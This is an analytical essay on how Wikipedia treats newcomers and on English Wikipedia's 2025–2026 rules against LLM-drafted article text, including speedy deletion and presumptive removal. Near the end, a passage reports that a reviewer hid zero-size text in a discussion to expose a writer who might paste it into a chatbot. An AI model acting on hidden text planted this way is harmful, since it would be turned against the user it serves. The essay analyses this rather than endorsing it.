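Reviewers did not become clearly stricter or more lenient toward any group, as measured by the share of edits they reverted. The total number of rejected edits, visible or not, fell by 0.54 standard deviations for people without accounts, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests the researchers ran. The change was close to zero for first-time registered editors and too uncertain to interpret for returning editors.

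The simplest explanation for the fall among people without accounts is that some of them stopped contributing when their changes no longer appeared immediately. They made fewer edits, by about 0.63 standard deviations, and reviewers reverted a similar share as before, so they probably had not learned to write better edits.

Tran and colleagues estimate that FlaggedRevs made registered newcomers only slightly less likely to return. Before the system was introduced, about 67% of those whose first edits never reached readers came back for another session within 60 days, and FlaggedRevs reduced this by an estimated 2%. Returning once is much easier than meeting the survival measure in *The Rise and Decline*, so the result is little evidence of whether these people became regular editors.

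The study had an 80% chance of detecting a sudden shift of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could also have missed moderate effects and could easily have missed smaller ones. An average across the 17 editions could also hide harm in those where review was slow. The typical wait for review of an edit by someone without an account was two hours on German Wikipedia and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, according to statistics the authors collected later.

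Rejections of edits by people without accounts rose sharply in the month FlaggedRevs was adopted. It put old edits into the queue as well as new ones, and reviewers reverted many of the old ones, which had presumably survived because nobody had examined them closely. This fits the idea that flags increase reverts largely by getting reviewers to read the edits.

### From damage to AI authorship

If a coloured dot can double the chance that reviewers revert nearly identical edits, an "AI-written" label could plausibly change their decisions too. It would at least draw the attention of people looking for AI text. But the size of the effect of Wikipedia's damage flags isn't a reliable estimate for AI labels, because damage flags are based on predicted harm rather than the source of the text.

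A reviewer can usually tell by reading whether an edit flagged orange is damaging, and can ignore the flag if the edit is fine. An AI flag is harder to check this way, because a careful human and a chatbot can produce the same sentence. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) sorts the reasons Wikipedia editors give for flagging text as AI-generated, which include a high density of "AI vocabulary", puffery, a user's pattern of behaviour and a sense that the text "feels" like AI. Puffery is a fault whoever wrote it, but vocabulary and feel are much weaker grounds for removing an accurate, well-sourced sentence, and a flag could make a reviewer more confident in them than they deserve.

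English Wikipedia's guideline against LLM-generated text, which Adair (2026) describes in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, applies even to text that does no harm. A reviewer who trusts an AI flag therefore has grounds to revert an edit without finding anything else wrong with it, so an AI flag could have a larger effect than a damage flag. But the guideline, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), requires more than stylistic signs before editors are punished, and recommends checking whether the text meets the core content policies.

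An organisation can also use an AI flag only to decide which text to check. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports students who edit Wikipedia for their courses, does this with a commercial AI detector. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a flag as a reason to check a passage further, not proof that AI wrote it. Used this way, a flag should increase rejections mainly for text that fails the check.

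Researchers could measure the effect of such a flag with the same method if software applied the flag above a fixed score and contributors could not easily control which side of that score they landed on. The method would not work for labels that contributors add themselves. *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, 2026) reviews a proposal for tags that state how much AI contributed to an edit. Its proposers acknowledge that editors often have reasons to hide their tools. People who choose to add such a tag may be more careful than those who do not, so simply comparing revert rates could make the tag look harmless even if it turned reviewers against good edits.

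## Does helping newcomers keep them?

Newcomers who stay after someone helps them might have stayed anyway, just as some who leave after a revert would have left anyway. The first evaluations of the Teahouse, a forum where new editors ask experienced ones for help, could not rule this out, because they compared newcomers who took up an invitation with newcomers who ignored it. A better test is to choose at random who gets the help. Researchers have done this with four of the best-known programmes:

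| Help | Eligible newcomers | Groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to the Teahouse (English Wikipedia, 2014–15) | At least five edits within 48 hours of registering | 11,674 with an invitation, 3,092 without | Invitees over 10% likelier to be still editing, on two of six measures |
| Invitation to the Wikipedia Adventure, an interactive tutorial (English Wikipedia) | New accounts whose edits looked well meant | 1,751 with, 216 without | No significant change in the amount or quality of editing over six months |
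| Symbolic award (German Wikipedia, 2012–13) | Edits at least five days apart and a contribution still in place | 1,617 with, 2,390 without | 42% active the next month, against 35% |
| Newcomer Homepage (27 other editions, 2021) | Almost all new accounts | 244,060 in total, 80% with the homepage | Slightly more first edits, no change in how many returned |

### Four experiments

In the Teahouse experiment, a bot posted invitations to the forum on newcomers' talk pages. Morgan and Halfaker (2018) compared everyone the bot invited, including people who never visited the forum, with a control group. In *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, they conclude that the invitations kept more newcomers editing in both the short and the long term.

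The evidence that the Teahouse helps retain newcomers is limited. Meta-Wiki's *Research:Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) measured retention over three periods, using thresholds of at least one edit and at least five edits. In the preliminary analysis, only two of the six differences were statistically significant (p = 0.048 and 0.031), and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests. Three of the other four were in the same direction, which is mildly reassuring, but the tests overlap because they follow the same people.

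A later experiment on French Wikipedia gives more reason for doubt. Bayer (2021), in *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention*, reports that J. Nathan Matias and colleagues tested prewritten welcome messages on 57,084 new accounts and found no significant effect on whether people edited within a week, even when the message offered mentorship. Matias and colleagues suggest that the Teahouse result may have been a false positive, but note that the two experiments offered different things. The Teahouse invited people who had already made five edits to a place where others answered questions, which is more useful than greeting someone who may never have edited.

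The Wikipedia Adventure is a game that teaches newcomers to cite sources, write neutrally and talk to other editors through a series of "missions". Only 386 of the 1,751 people invited played any of it. Those who played liked it, but it had no effect on how much they edited. The Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* offers several possible explanations. A friendly tutorial may not make up for unfriendly messages afterwards, people may have enjoyed the game but not the editing, or those who chose to play might have edited just as much without it.

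The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. If playing led people to make 25% more edits, the average across all invitees would rise by only about 5%, which is far too small a change to detect with a control group of 216.

The award on German Wikipedia had the clearest effect. For *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) started each month with about 3,000 people who had just made their first edit to an article. She removed those who had not edited again at least five days later, along with vandals, advertisers and people whose contributions had all disappeared. She then chose 150 at random from the roughly 370 who remained. Each winner got a picture of an edelweiss on their talk page and a place on a public list.

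Winners were still more likely than the control group to be active in each of the next four quarters. However, the gain was smaller for article editing. In the month after the award, 36% of winners edited articles, compared with 32% of the control group. Part of the seven-point gain in activity therefore came from people who were active only elsewhere on the site, such as on talk pages. Gallus suggests that the award made newcomers feel they belonged, or gave them recognition and a reputation to maintain.

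Even private thanks may help keep newcomers. Nieman Lab, a journalism site, reported on experiments in which Matias and other researchers encouraged volunteers on four Wikipedias to thank fellow editors. According to Bayer, thanking new editors led more of them to stay but did not increase the time they contributed.

The Newcomer Homepage suggests simple tasks, such as adding links to an article on a topic the newcomer has chosen. It slightly raised the share of newcomers who made an acceptable edit within a day of registering. Warncke-Wang and colleagues describe the gain as roughly 1%. Their regression implies a rise from 23.1% in the control group to about 23.7%.

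This average combines opposite effects. About a quarter of newcomers were in the middle of an edit when they registered, and the invitation to visit the homepage seems to have distracted some of them from finishing it. The homepage helped people who said they had registered only to read. Among those who had never edited before, the regression implies that the share making a first edit rose from 3.8% to nearly 6%. Many people who did the suggested tasks did them instead of other edits. The homepage did not change how often other editors reverted newcomers' work.

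### When a mentor replies

Warncke-Wang and colleagues left the homepage's mentorship feature out of their evaluation. It gives each new account a mentor, an experienced volunteer who has agreed to answer questions. If the retired engineer wanted to know why someone had removed her sentences about the bridge, she could type her question into a box, and the software would post it on her mentor's talk page.

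Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, collected all 42,316 questions that newcomers asked this way on English Wikipedia between May 2021 and April 2026. About a quarter never got a reply. Mentors differed in how often they replied: the most responsive third had answered 92% of the questions they had received earlier, and the least responsive third only 51%. Overwork does not seem to be the main reason questions went unanswered. The number of newcomers asking questions each month rose from 1.2 per available mentor in mid-2023 to 6.7 in early 2025, yet the share without a reply stayed between 22% and 28% every year.

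The researchers took the first question from each of 34,073 newcomers and checked whether that person edited an article in the 14 days after the reply. Newcomers who got a reply were 4.6 percentage points more likely to edit than those who did not. But mentors more often answered people who would have kept editing anyway, so the researchers had to compare newcomers who were similar before they asked their questions.

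They recorded 164 characteristics of each newcomer and question, including how much the person had edited, how many of those edits other editors had reverted, how polite the question was, what it was about and when it arrived. Finding two people who match on all 164 is practically impossible. The researchers instead used the characteristics to estimate each person's chance of getting a reply, called a propensity score, and sorted everyone into ten groups by that score. The effect of a reply is then a weighted average of the differences within the groups:

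effect = Σ (nₖ / n) × (aₖ − uₖ)

Here aₖ and uₖ are the shares of answered and unanswered newcomers in group k who went on to edit, nₖ is the number of answered newcomers in that group, and n is the number of answered newcomers in all ten groups. People in the same group can still differ on any one characteristic, but these differences should largely cancel out. After the sorting, the answered and unanswered newcomers were very similar on all 164 characteristics.

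This reduced the difference to 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.0. About 22.2% of the 25,760 newcomers who got a reply edited an article within 14 days, compared with an estimated 20.3% if nobody had replied, a difference of about 470 editors.

Reviewers mostly accepted the additional edits. A reply raised by 1.9 percentage points the share of newcomers who edited and had at least 80% of their edits survive the first 48 hours. It did not change the share who edited but had less than 80% of their edits survive.

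### What the comparison cannot exclude

The 164 characteristics do not include how much free time a newcomer had or how determined she was. Zhou, Chen and Budak calculate that such a hidden factor could explain the whole effect if it made newcomers about 1.4 times as likely to get a reply and 1.4 times as likely to edit. Making each 1.2 times as likely would be enough for the confidence interval to include zero. Determination could easily affect editing that much, but it is harder to see how it could affect replies that much, because mentors know little about a newcomer beyond her question and her public edits, and the researchers controlled for much of both.

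The software assigns mentors at random, but even this study is too small to use that to test whether replies keep newcomers editing. The test would compare everyone whose mentor was in the most responsive third with everyone whose mentor was in the least responsive third, which would be close to a true experiment. Newcomers in the first group got a reply 92.7% of the time, and those in the second 55.5%. If a reply adds 1.8 points, that 37-point difference in replies should produce a difference in editing of only about 0.7 points. With roughly 10,600 newcomers in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.1 points in either direction.

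The estimate also depends on when the 14 days begin, because newcomers edit most in the first hours after asking. The researchers counted from the reply for newcomers who got one. They gave each unanswered newcomer a waiting time drawn at random from those of answered newcomers, which had a median of 5.7 hours. When they instead counted from the question for both groups, the effect fell to 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero. A smaller effect is expected, since this version also counts edits made before the reply arrived, which the reply cannot have caused. Still, under this count, replies appear to matter less to whether newcomers edit at all in the two weeks after asking.

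The evidence for a lasting effect is weak. The researchers followed 19,512 of the newcomers for a year and made eight comparisons after the first two weeks. All eight favoured the people who got a reply, but only one was significant after correction for multiple tests, a 1.5-percentage-point gain in the share who edited at least once in the second half of the year. Either a reply has a small effect throughout that is hard to detect, or the late gain is partly luck. Both are more likely than a reply having no effect for months and then starting to work. Only about 3% of newcomers in each group edited an article in the twelfth month.

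### Which questions are worth answering

The benefit of a reply seems to depend on what the newcomer asked. The researchers used an LLM to classify the questions and checked its labels against those of two people. The table shows how much a reply changed the share of newcomers editing an article within 14 days, in percentage points:

| What the newcomer asked about | Newcomers | Effect of a reply | 95% interval |
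|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on their work | 1,864 | +4.0 | −1.2 to 9.1 |
| Rules and norms | 5,974 | +3.4 | 0.3 to 6.6 |
| How to do something specific | 15,750 | +2.4 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
| Nothing to do with editing, such as a greeting | 6,424 | +0.6 | −1.1 to 2.1 |
| What to work on | 4,528 | −1.6 | −4.6 to 1.2 |

The intervals overlap too much to conclude that explaining the rules helps most. The effect of a reply differed significantly for only one type of question, what to work on, where it was 4.2 points smaller than for the rest.

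One plausible reason is that newcomers who ask how to add a citation already have a sentence that needs one, so they can use the answer immediately. Newcomers who ask what to edit still have to choose an article, find a fault in it and learn how to fix it. The Newcomer Homepage offers them a list of tasks, but Zhou, Chen and Budak did not test whether the list works better for them than a reply.

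Newcomers who got a faster reply, or one that stayed closer to their question, edited more. In a close reading of 54 cases, 61% of replies to newcomers who kept editing contained the answer, compared with 31% of replies to those who stopped. Replies without the answer often just linked to a help page. These are only associations, and mentors who answer quickly may be better mentors in other ways.

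### Why the gains are small

A single message can change the behaviour only of newcomers who are undecided about whether to keep editing. Some will edit whether or not anyone replies, and many more have already done the one thing they came to do. The programmes with the clearest gains left out much of this second group. Gallus gave awards only to people who had already come back after at least five days, and the Teahouse invited only those who had made five edits. Nearly all newcomers got the homepage, including the large majority who made no acceptable edit on their first day. Comparing these results therefore can't fairly show that Gallus's award works better than the homepage's list of tasks.

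Most of these programmes also leave the rest of Wikipedia unchanged. A mentor can explain what counts as a good source, but cannot stop the next reviewer from reverting an edit without explanation, and newcomers whose work is reverted are less likely to stay. In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012) tested different wordings of the standard messages that newcomers receive after a revert. Personal messages in which the reviewer took responsibility for the decision worked much better, although the best approach depended on why the newcomer had joined. This is some of the most direct support for the prediction that personal help keeps contributors, and reviewers could act on it with little effort.

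### What the help assumes

Each programme depends on the newcomer. A mentor can help only someone who asks a question. The tutorial works only if players remember its lessons when they edit, and an award is worth giving only to someone who may come back and cares what other editors think.

A newcomer who pastes in text from a chatbot may or may not meet these conditions. She may not ask a mentor anything, because the text is fluent and she sees no reason to doubt it, or because the chatbot answers in seconds while a mentor takes hours. She may ask her first question only after someone reverts her edit. That is still a good time to help her, since questions about rules and about people's own work were among those where a reply made a detectable difference.

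But the reply newcomers get may be less encouraging than it used to be. The engineer who is told "Add a source and try again" knows what to do next. A newcomer whose text broke the rule against LLM-written articles is told to write it herself, and if she used the chatbot because she finds writing hard, even a prompt and friendly reply may not keep her editing. If she does rewrite it, she will have learned something she can use in her next edit.

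## How have English Wikipedia's rules on AI-drafted text developed?

For more than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, English Wikipedia had no rule specifically about AI-written articles. Reviewers relied on policies that apply to every contributor, such as the requirement that published sources support what an article says. According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, an overview by Wikipedia volunteers from November 2025, these policies already covered many of the problems for which other platforms had to write new rules. Editors then adopted four specific rules in fairly quick succession:

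| Rule | Adopted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Speedy deletion | August 2025, widened August 2026 | Whole pages with unmistakable signs of AI writing |
| First guideline on writing with LLMs | November 2025 | New articles generated "from scratch" |
| Expanded guideline | March 2026 | Any article text that an LLM generated or rewrote, with two exceptions |
| Presumptive removal | 2026 | Past edits by people with a history of AI use |

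### Speedy deletion and its tests

Some editors had been organising the removal of AI text since 2023, when they founded WikiProject AI Cleanup. A WikiProject is a team of volunteers who coordinate work on one subject or task, with no special authority over other editors. One of the founders, Ellia Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, later helped write the speedy deletion rule and proposed the March 2026 guideline.

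The project's own example of the problem it handles is an article about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*. According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), the article contained AI-written passages that cited German and French sources. The sources were real, so a reviewer who only checked that the links worked would have noticed nothing wrong, but both were off topic, and the French one was about a different species.

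The project's guide therefore tells volunteers to use odd wording only as a starting point. They should then check whether the sources support the text, look at the author's other recent additions, and talk to the author to explain the rules and, if unsure, ask about AI use. If the clean-up is too big for one person, they can take it to a public noticeboard for AI problems.

Early attempts at a general rule failed. In Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), Lebleu attributes this to editors finding the proposals too vague or too rigid, though they agreed something had to change. The first rule to pass was much narrower. It added criterion G15 for speedy deletion, which Wikipedia's policy reserves for pages with no practical chance of surviving a discussion.

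G15 originally applied to pages that only an LLM could plausibly have produced and that nobody had properly reviewed. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing counts three indicators, which 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* (2025) illustrates:

1. The page contains words the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or "as a large language model".
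2. It cites books, articles or papers that do not exist.
3. It cites real works that have nothing to do with the subject, such as a paper on a beetle in an article about computer science.

Lebleu told 404 Media that people who leave the chatbot's greeting on a page have evidently not read the page, so nothing else on it can be trusted. This reasoning is convincing for the first indicator but weaker for the other two, because a careful person can mistype a reference or cite a web page that later disappears. According to 林, by October 2026 reviewers had to rule out such explanations, and a single faulty citation was not enough.

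Wikipedia's rules have never let editors conclude from writing style alone that AI wrote a page. Curly quotation marks and words like "breathtaking" may arouse suspicion, but *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* (2025) notes that such features cannot be the only basis for that conclusion. A high score from an AI detector is not enough either. The page's creator can object on its talk page before an administrator decides whether to delete it, and can ask for a review if the page is deleted.

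Lebleu called the criterion a "band-aid", since much AI text shows none of these signs. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that editors added more technical indicators in August 2026. They also changed what the criterion covers from "LLM-generated pages without human review" to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". Under the old wording, a leftover greeting counted as proof that nobody had checked the page, whereas the new wording seems to require only proof that an LLM wrote it.

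### From new articles to all article text

The first general guideline took effect on 24 November 2025, according to Willison (2025). It came out of a request for comment, a public discussion that one editor closes by judging what the participants agreed on. Its only instruction was not to use LLMs to generate new articles "from scratch". It did not prohibit editors from having a chatbot add five paragraphs to an existing article, and it was unclear whether "from scratch" included an article that a chatbot had written from sources the editor supplied.

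Administrators were already blocking people over AI use by then. A graph in *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* (Bri, Soni and HaeB, October 2025) shows the number of edits by accounts blocked for this reason doubling about every 100 days, which would be more than twelvefold growth in a year. But the graph does not measure the growth of AI text itself, because administrators may also have become quicker to block.

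In the comments under the article, the editor Piotr Konieczny asked which policy justified these blocks. Another editor, Silverseren, answered that there was none apart from the speedy deletion criterion. A third suggested the general rules against disruptive editing. At least in this case, enforcement seems to have come before the rule, which fits the prediction that habits turn into policies.

Editors did not approve a fuller version of the guideline, but the discussion ended with a recorded consensus for something "in the spirit of this draft". Lebleu then proposed the guideline that editors accepted on 20 March 2026. 404 Media reported a vote of 40 to 2, and Adair describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors.

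Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) now prohibits using an LLM to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask an LLM to suggest improvements to their own writing, and adopt some of them after checking that the LLM has added no content of its own. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they follow separate translation guidance.

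Under the first exception, the retired engineer could ask a chatbot to tidy her sentences about the bridge and accept a better verb. If the chatbot also added the flood's death toll, she would have to leave that out. To include it, she would have to find the number in a source and write the sentence herself.

Some people write like a chatbot without using one, so the guideline requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions and advises reviewers to look at the editor's other recent edits.

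Other rules cover what people write outside articles. Editors may strike out or collapse talk page comments that an LLM obviously wrote, and administrators are likely to reject a blocked person's appeal with little consideration if it appears AI-written. Newcomers who use chatbots because they struggle to write in English may also need help explaining themselves after a revert, and using a chatbot for that would count against them.

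Other language editions make their own rules. According to Lebleu, German Wikipedia adopted a similar policy before English Wikipedia did. Ukrainian Wikipedia followed in May 2026, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). The Ukrainian policy also bans generating or rewriting articles with LLMs. Editors may still use LLMs to proofread their own text, to help with tasks such as finding sources, and to translate if they know both languages and check the result carefully.

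### Removing edits without reading them

The March guideline did not settle what to do about AI text already in the encyclopedia. Someone who has pasted in chatbot paragraphs for a year may have left hundreds, many with sources that a reviewer would have to find and read. At 15 minutes each, checking 200 paragraphs would take 50 hours. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets reviewers skip those checks if they can show that the author has a history of AI use.

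First, one of four things must be true of the author:

- An administrator has blocked them, fully or partly, for using AI.
- They are inactive, which means they have made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days.
- They have disclosed their AI use and agreed to the clean-up.
- Editors have agreed at a noticeboard that presumptive removal is appropriate.

If the author is blocked, they must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal or discussion of the block can be under way.

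Second, the edits must match the timing and pattern of other edits that reviewers have already judged very likely to be AI-generated, so reviewers have to work out when the person began using AI. Edits made before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 are in effect exempt, because an LLM is very unlikely to have written them.

Suppose a local historian joined Wikipedia in 2019, began pasting in chatbot text in January 2025 and was blocked for it on 1 June 2026. If he does not appeal, then about a week later reviewers can start reverting, without reading them, the paragraphs he has added since January 2025 that resemble those already identified as AI-written. They cannot do this to his spelling corrections from the same period, because those do not fit the pattern, or to the articles he wrote in 2019, because those are too old.

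In the edit summary, a reviewer who makes such a revert should link to the guideline and to a discussion that justifies the removal, and invite other editors to restore the text if they will take responsibility for it. A reason specific to the article is recommended but optional.

If the historian is the only significant author of an article, a reviewer can propose it for deletion instead. Anyone can remove the proposal within five days. If no one does, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the guideline's requirements and deletes the article. The administrator has to confirm that the historian's record justifies deletion, but does not have to check whether the article is accurate.

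An ordinary proposed deletion allows a week for objections, and reviewers can propose it only once for each article. The AI version allows less time, can be repeated, and takes much more work to contest. Before restoring the text, an editor must check that its sources are reliable and support it, decide whether it belongs in the article, and fix any problems with tone or copyright. If other editors still object, the person who restored it must win agreement.

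The same duties apply to anyone who asks an administrator to restore a deleted article. Editors who repeatedly restore text that breaks the rules will probably face sanctions. Reviewers are allowed to skip checking the text, so in practice a good paragraph survives only if someone cares enough to check it.

The guideline sets no minimum for how many edits reviewers must check before treating the rest as AI-written. Ten paragraphs might be enough evidence if all ten have invented sources, but much less convincing if only six do. The link to a public discussion at least lets other editors see how strong the evidence was.

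### Arguments over the rules

Lebleu's main argument is that a chatbot can produce a bogus article in seconds, while Wikipedia settles most questions through discussions that take days or weeks. Lebleu told 404 Media in 2025 that people write bad articles too, but "not at the same rate". By March 2026, administrators were receiving more and more reports about LLMs, and editors "were being overwhelmed". Lebleu also worried about AI agents, which can edit around the clock.

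This argument supports faster deletion, but it does not explain why editors should reject AI text that someone has carefully checked. According to The Slop News, an AI-written news site, the editor NicheSports gave a reason in the March discussion, arguing that "almost no one" checks LLM output well enough, although most people think they do. If so, an exception for reviewed text would let in a lot of text that nobody had checked properly. The claim is plausible, given how long it takes to read sources, but it rests on editors' experience rather than a measurement.

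Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, also thinks AI-drafted text is too unreliable. He said in June 2026 that newer models invent facts less often, but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

Barkeep49, an editor who wrote an early essay on the difficulties AI would cause Wikipedia, supports the guideline partly because, he told Adair, it is important to Wikipedians that humans write their content. He hopes readers will come to see the advantages of a human-written encyclopedia. Better models would weaken Wales's objection but not this one. A newcomer who learns to check sources can overcome doubts about accuracy without satisfying someone who objects to AI authorship itself.

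David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the March guideline but did not think it was strict enough.

GreenLipstickLesbian, one of the few who opposed it, argued that it gives people a reason to lie about using AI, according to The Slop News. Presumptive removal strengthens this argument in one respect, because editors who admit to using AI and agree to a clean-up allow others to revert their past work unread, while those who deny it keep their work unless someone gathers evidence against them. Agreeing to a clean-up is voluntary, though, and an editor who admits early to using AI may avoid a block.

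The rules can also harm people who have not used AI. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on a website about forum software, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years describes being falsely accused over an article they had mostly written themselves. They complained to the Wikimedia Foundation and to English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that rules on disputes, but neither had taken up the complaint.

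The same person criticises how reviewers treated the writer of an article on Fern Cave, a California site culturally significant to the Modoc people. The writer had to deny four times that they had used AI. A reviewer had also hidden text in the discussion, in letters of zero size, which might have exposed the writer if they had pasted the discussion into a chatbot to draft a reply, but it revealed no AI use. The same person also mentions reports that several editors left German Wikipedia after what they considered unfair attacks over AI.

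This critic is in a dispute with Wikipedia and gives only one side of it, but the account shows how difficult it is to answer an accusation of using AI. Writers can rarely prove that they wrote a sentence without help, even when they can prove that its source exists. The guideline requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions, but accusations on a talk page can still distress someone who is never sanctioned.

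The number of good edits lost to presumptive removal is harder to judge, because reviewers who revert edits without reading them do not find out which ones were sound. Someone could estimate the loss by checking the sources in a random sample of the removed edits.

### Judging the contributor instead of the edit

Reviewers usually consider whether they can improve an edit before removing it. Presumptive removal lets them skip this step once editors have established that the edit's author has a history of AI use. By contrast, reviewers are not supposed to hold a good-faith newcomer's first mistakes against everything else the newcomer writes.

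Reviewers have never judged newcomers by their edits alone. The study of damage flags found that reviewers were more likely to revert people without accounts, even when the edits had similar scores. Presumptive removal makes the author's record an official reason for a revert, but it requires evidence about that person rather than a guess based on their type of account. In that respect, it is fairer than the informal suspicion newcomers have long faced.

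Wikipedia's rules on copyright violations already allowed presumptive deletion, and the AI guideline links to that procedure. So when editors needed a way to deal with large amounts of AI text, they had a model in how they handled copied text rather than beginners' mistakes.

Wikipedia's past treatment of newcomers is still a reasonable guide to how editors respond to a first offence. AI Cleanup advises editors to talk to the author and explain the rules, which is close to what a good reviewer would do for any beginner. Speedy deletion is harsher, but newcomers have long faced that too. One editor on the talk page for the speedy deletion criteria called the process "inherently bitey", because a newcomer who writes an article in good faith sees it deleted and gets a pile of warnings without advice on what to do next.

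Presumptive removal should drive away fewer contributors than its severity suggests, because many of the people it affects have already been blocked or stopped editing. However, its definition of "inactive" also includes newcomers. Someone who registered last week and has made four edits counts as inactive, even if she is still editing. Reviewers would still need evidence that her edits were AI-generated, but not a block, her agreement or a consensus at a noticeboard, so she has less protection than an established editor who makes ten edits a month.

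### Are the rules hardening?

Editors replaced the November 2025 guideline within four months and widened the speedy deletion criterion after a year. In the years after 2006, by contrast, editors proposed fewer and fewer new rules, and few passed. The speed of the recent changes seems to contradict the prediction that rules become harder to change.

But Wikipedia's earlier rules also multiplied before they became hard to change, and the rules on AI may be at the same early stage. If so, their quick adoption fits the earlier pattern and is little evidence of how easy they will be to change in 2030.

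So far, every successful proposal has also made the rules stricter or extended them to more text. The prediction is about whether people can change the rules, and strict rules can still be easy to change, so the recent amendments do not test it very well.

There is better evidence for the other half of the prediction, that established members set the rules. The people who shaped or publicly backed the rules include a former Wikimedian of the Year, an influential veteran and an administrator who is also a founder of AI Cleanup. The March discussion was also small, with about 40 people deciding a rule for all article text. By comparison, 89 took part in a 2026 discussion about adding a weekly article for improvement to the Main Page.

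Still, with only two votes opposed and 40 in favor, a larger discussion might well have reached the same result. Newcomers who depend on chatbots had the most to lose, but they were unlikely to know about the discussion.

Lebleu said in 2025 that Wikipedia has no firm rules and that editors can revisit their decisions as the technology changes. A proposal to allow LLM text that a named editor has checked against its sources would test whether they will, especially if it came from people who joined after March 2026. Judging by the earlier record on rule pages, it would probably do better if a veteran editor signed it.

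## Do newcomers and experienced editors get the same reception for AI-drafted edits?

Experienced editors, who wrote most of the rules on AI-drafted text, seem to get into less trouble than newcomers for submitting it. The main evidence is 16 interviews by Zhou and colleagues, in which newcomers mostly described rejection and experienced editors mostly described approval or no reaction.

### What the 16 editors reported

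The researchers posted an invitation on a Wikimedia project page and asked participants to suggest others. They also searched for editors who appeared to have used LLMs and wrote to them. Eleven people spoke to the researchers over Zoom, for about an hour on average, and five answered by email.

The participants had made between about 10 and more than 159,000 edits. The paper's division between new and experienced editors reflects how much people had edited more than how long ago they had registered. The new editors include the person with about 10 edits, who had joined more than five years earlier, and the experienced editors include someone with 5,300 edits who had joined within the past two years.

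Four of the less experienced participants described how others reacted to their AI-drafted work. One published a draft and immediately got a message from an editor who thought an LLM had written it and didn't want that kind of material. Another was told that his text was "machine generated". A third was criticized for "promotional and essay-like articles". After an editor spotted the fourth participant's ChatGPT text, the participant removed all of it.

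The reception was different for four experienced editors. One had used ChatGPT to copyedit a section, and the person who had written it praised the result as better than he had ever seen. Another said that his LLM-assisted edits got the same reception as his other edits. A third edited the output so heavily that nobody noticed he had used an LLM, and the fourth had received no complaints and few reverts.

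The contrast is therefore based on the memories of about four people on each side who submitted edits, not on accounts from the reviewers who judged them. How the researchers found participants could also have exaggerated the contrast. A search for people who seem to have used LLMs will easily find newcomers whose use has already drawn complaints, and experienced editors who volunteer to discuss their LLM use are probably happy with how it has gone.

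In at least one of the four cases, and probably more, reviewers did not know that an LLM was involved, so they treated the text as they would human writing. The approval therefore does not show that reviewers forgive experienced editors for using AI.

When reviewers did suspect AI, experience offered less protection. An editor with 20 years' experience said a false accusation had "infuriated" him. Another experienced participant had seen people severely criticise an article for being AI-generated. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a case of editors attacking good work because of its origin. A third thought some of the mistrust came from confusion about "using LLMs", which people may assume means pasting in text without reading it.

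These interviews took place before English Wikipedia had specific rules on AI-written articles. The copyedit that won praise would probably break the March 2026 guideline, because someone else had written the section. Experienced editors now have more reason to keep quiet about using an LLM, and reviewers who find out can cite a rule.

### One sentence in two pairs of hands

Participants said that before publishing a chatbot's output, they evaluated whether it made sense and improved the article, verified its claims against sources, and changed the wording to suit Wikipedia's tone and format. All three steps are harder for someone who has rarely edited.

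Suppose the retired engineer asks a chatbot for a sentence about the bridge that replaced the one lost in the flood, and it produces this:

> The bridge is widely regarded as one of the region's finest feats of engineering and continues to draw visitors from around the world.

The chatbot cites a county survey of bridges. The survey is real, but it gives only the bridge's length and the year it opened.

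An experienced editor would question "widely regarded", because the sentence doesn't say who holds this opinion. He would check the survey, find nothing about the bridge's reputation or visitors, and delete both claims. He might then write that the present bridge opened in 1931 and is 40 metres long, and cite the survey. Or he might decide that an article about the town doesn't need the length of its bridge, and leave the sentence out.

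The engineer sees nothing wrong with the same sentence, which is grammatical and resembles descriptions of bridges on tourist websites. She clicks on the citation, finds her bridge in the survey, and reasonably concludes that the sentence has a source. A reviewer reads the survey more closely and reverts her edit. The promotional tone and irrelevant source make him suspect that a chatbot wrote the sentence.

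She could have learned from Wikipedia's written policies that articles must be neutral and supported by sources. Being suspicious of the phrase "widely regarded" is closer to a tacit norm and harder to learn from a policy. The 20-year veteran told the interviewers that he knew in his "gut" what should be in Wikipedia.

In this example, the reviewer can reject the engineer's sentence and accept the veteran's without considering who wrote either. The veteran's experience affects the reception by changing the text he submits. It also helps him comply with the current guideline, because he wrote the published sentence himself.

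The reviewer might also have been more lenient if the engineer's sentence had appeared under the veteran's name. The interviews cannot show whether this is true, because nobody compared identical edits under different names.

### Did newcomers ever start with small tasks?

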